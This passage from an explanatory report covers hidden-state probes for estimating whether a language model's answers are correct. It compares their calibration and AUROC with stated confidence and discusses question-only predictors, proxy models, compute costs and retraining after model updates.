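| ECE, before the answer | −0.18 | −0.01 | −0.20 |
| ECE, after the answer | −0.17 | −0.06 | −0.18 |
| AUROC, before the answer | +0.11 | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| AUROC, after the answer | +0.10 | +0.07 | +0.15 |

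The probes were trained on about 1,080 labelled questions per domain, while stated confidence was not fitted to any labels. The labels alone could account for much of the drop in ECE, since fitting stated confidence to them would also have corrected its scale. The gains in AUROC are harder to explain this way and suggest, as Kale argues, that the hidden states contain information about correctness that the models don't report. But a model that states 90% on nearly every question is a weak baseline, and the comparison does not include token probabilities.

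At most layers, probes on the hidden state after the answer had lower ECE than probes on the hidden state before it, and the best layers were usually in the middle of the network. Kale used this to train a predictor that needs less compute and reproduces the post-answer probe's estimate from the pre-answer hidden state alone. Kale reports that this predictor recovers much of the improvement in calibration and transfers between datasets in the same domain.

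A predictor that uses only the question can save the computation needed to write an answer, but it can only estimate how likely the model is to succeed on that question. It can't detect a mistake the model makes while writing. Kadavath and colleagues' earlier predictors have the same limit because they also used only the question.

### The cost of using a probe

A probe usually requires access to the model's weights, which companies rarely release for their largest models. The probe can instead use the states of a second, open model that reads the same text. In some of Srey and colleagues' tests, this worked about as well as using the original model's states, but it failed with other pairs of models, so each pair needs its own test. It also requires running another model over every answer.

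The probe takes little compute once the features exist, but collecting them is not always faster than asking the model again. In Tong and colleagues' measurements, FaithSCAN took 1,560 to 1,900 seconds per 100 answers, including generation, while P(True) took 1,140 to 1,200. Some methods that compare many samples took much longer in total than FaithSCAN.

A developer who updates a model has to run the new version on the labelled questions, grade its answers and fit the probe again. The new version may correct some errors and make others, so the old grades no longer apply, and its hidden states may represent the same information in different directions or have a different size. Mushtaq and colleagues report eight to nine hours of processor time to generate and grade the answers for one model and one dataset, and up to two more to train a scoring function. A program can grade multiple-choice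 answers, but free text needs a judge model and some human checks on the judge. On Srey and colleagues' sample of claims about books, one judge marked every claim true, so a probe trained on those labels would have had no errors to learn from.
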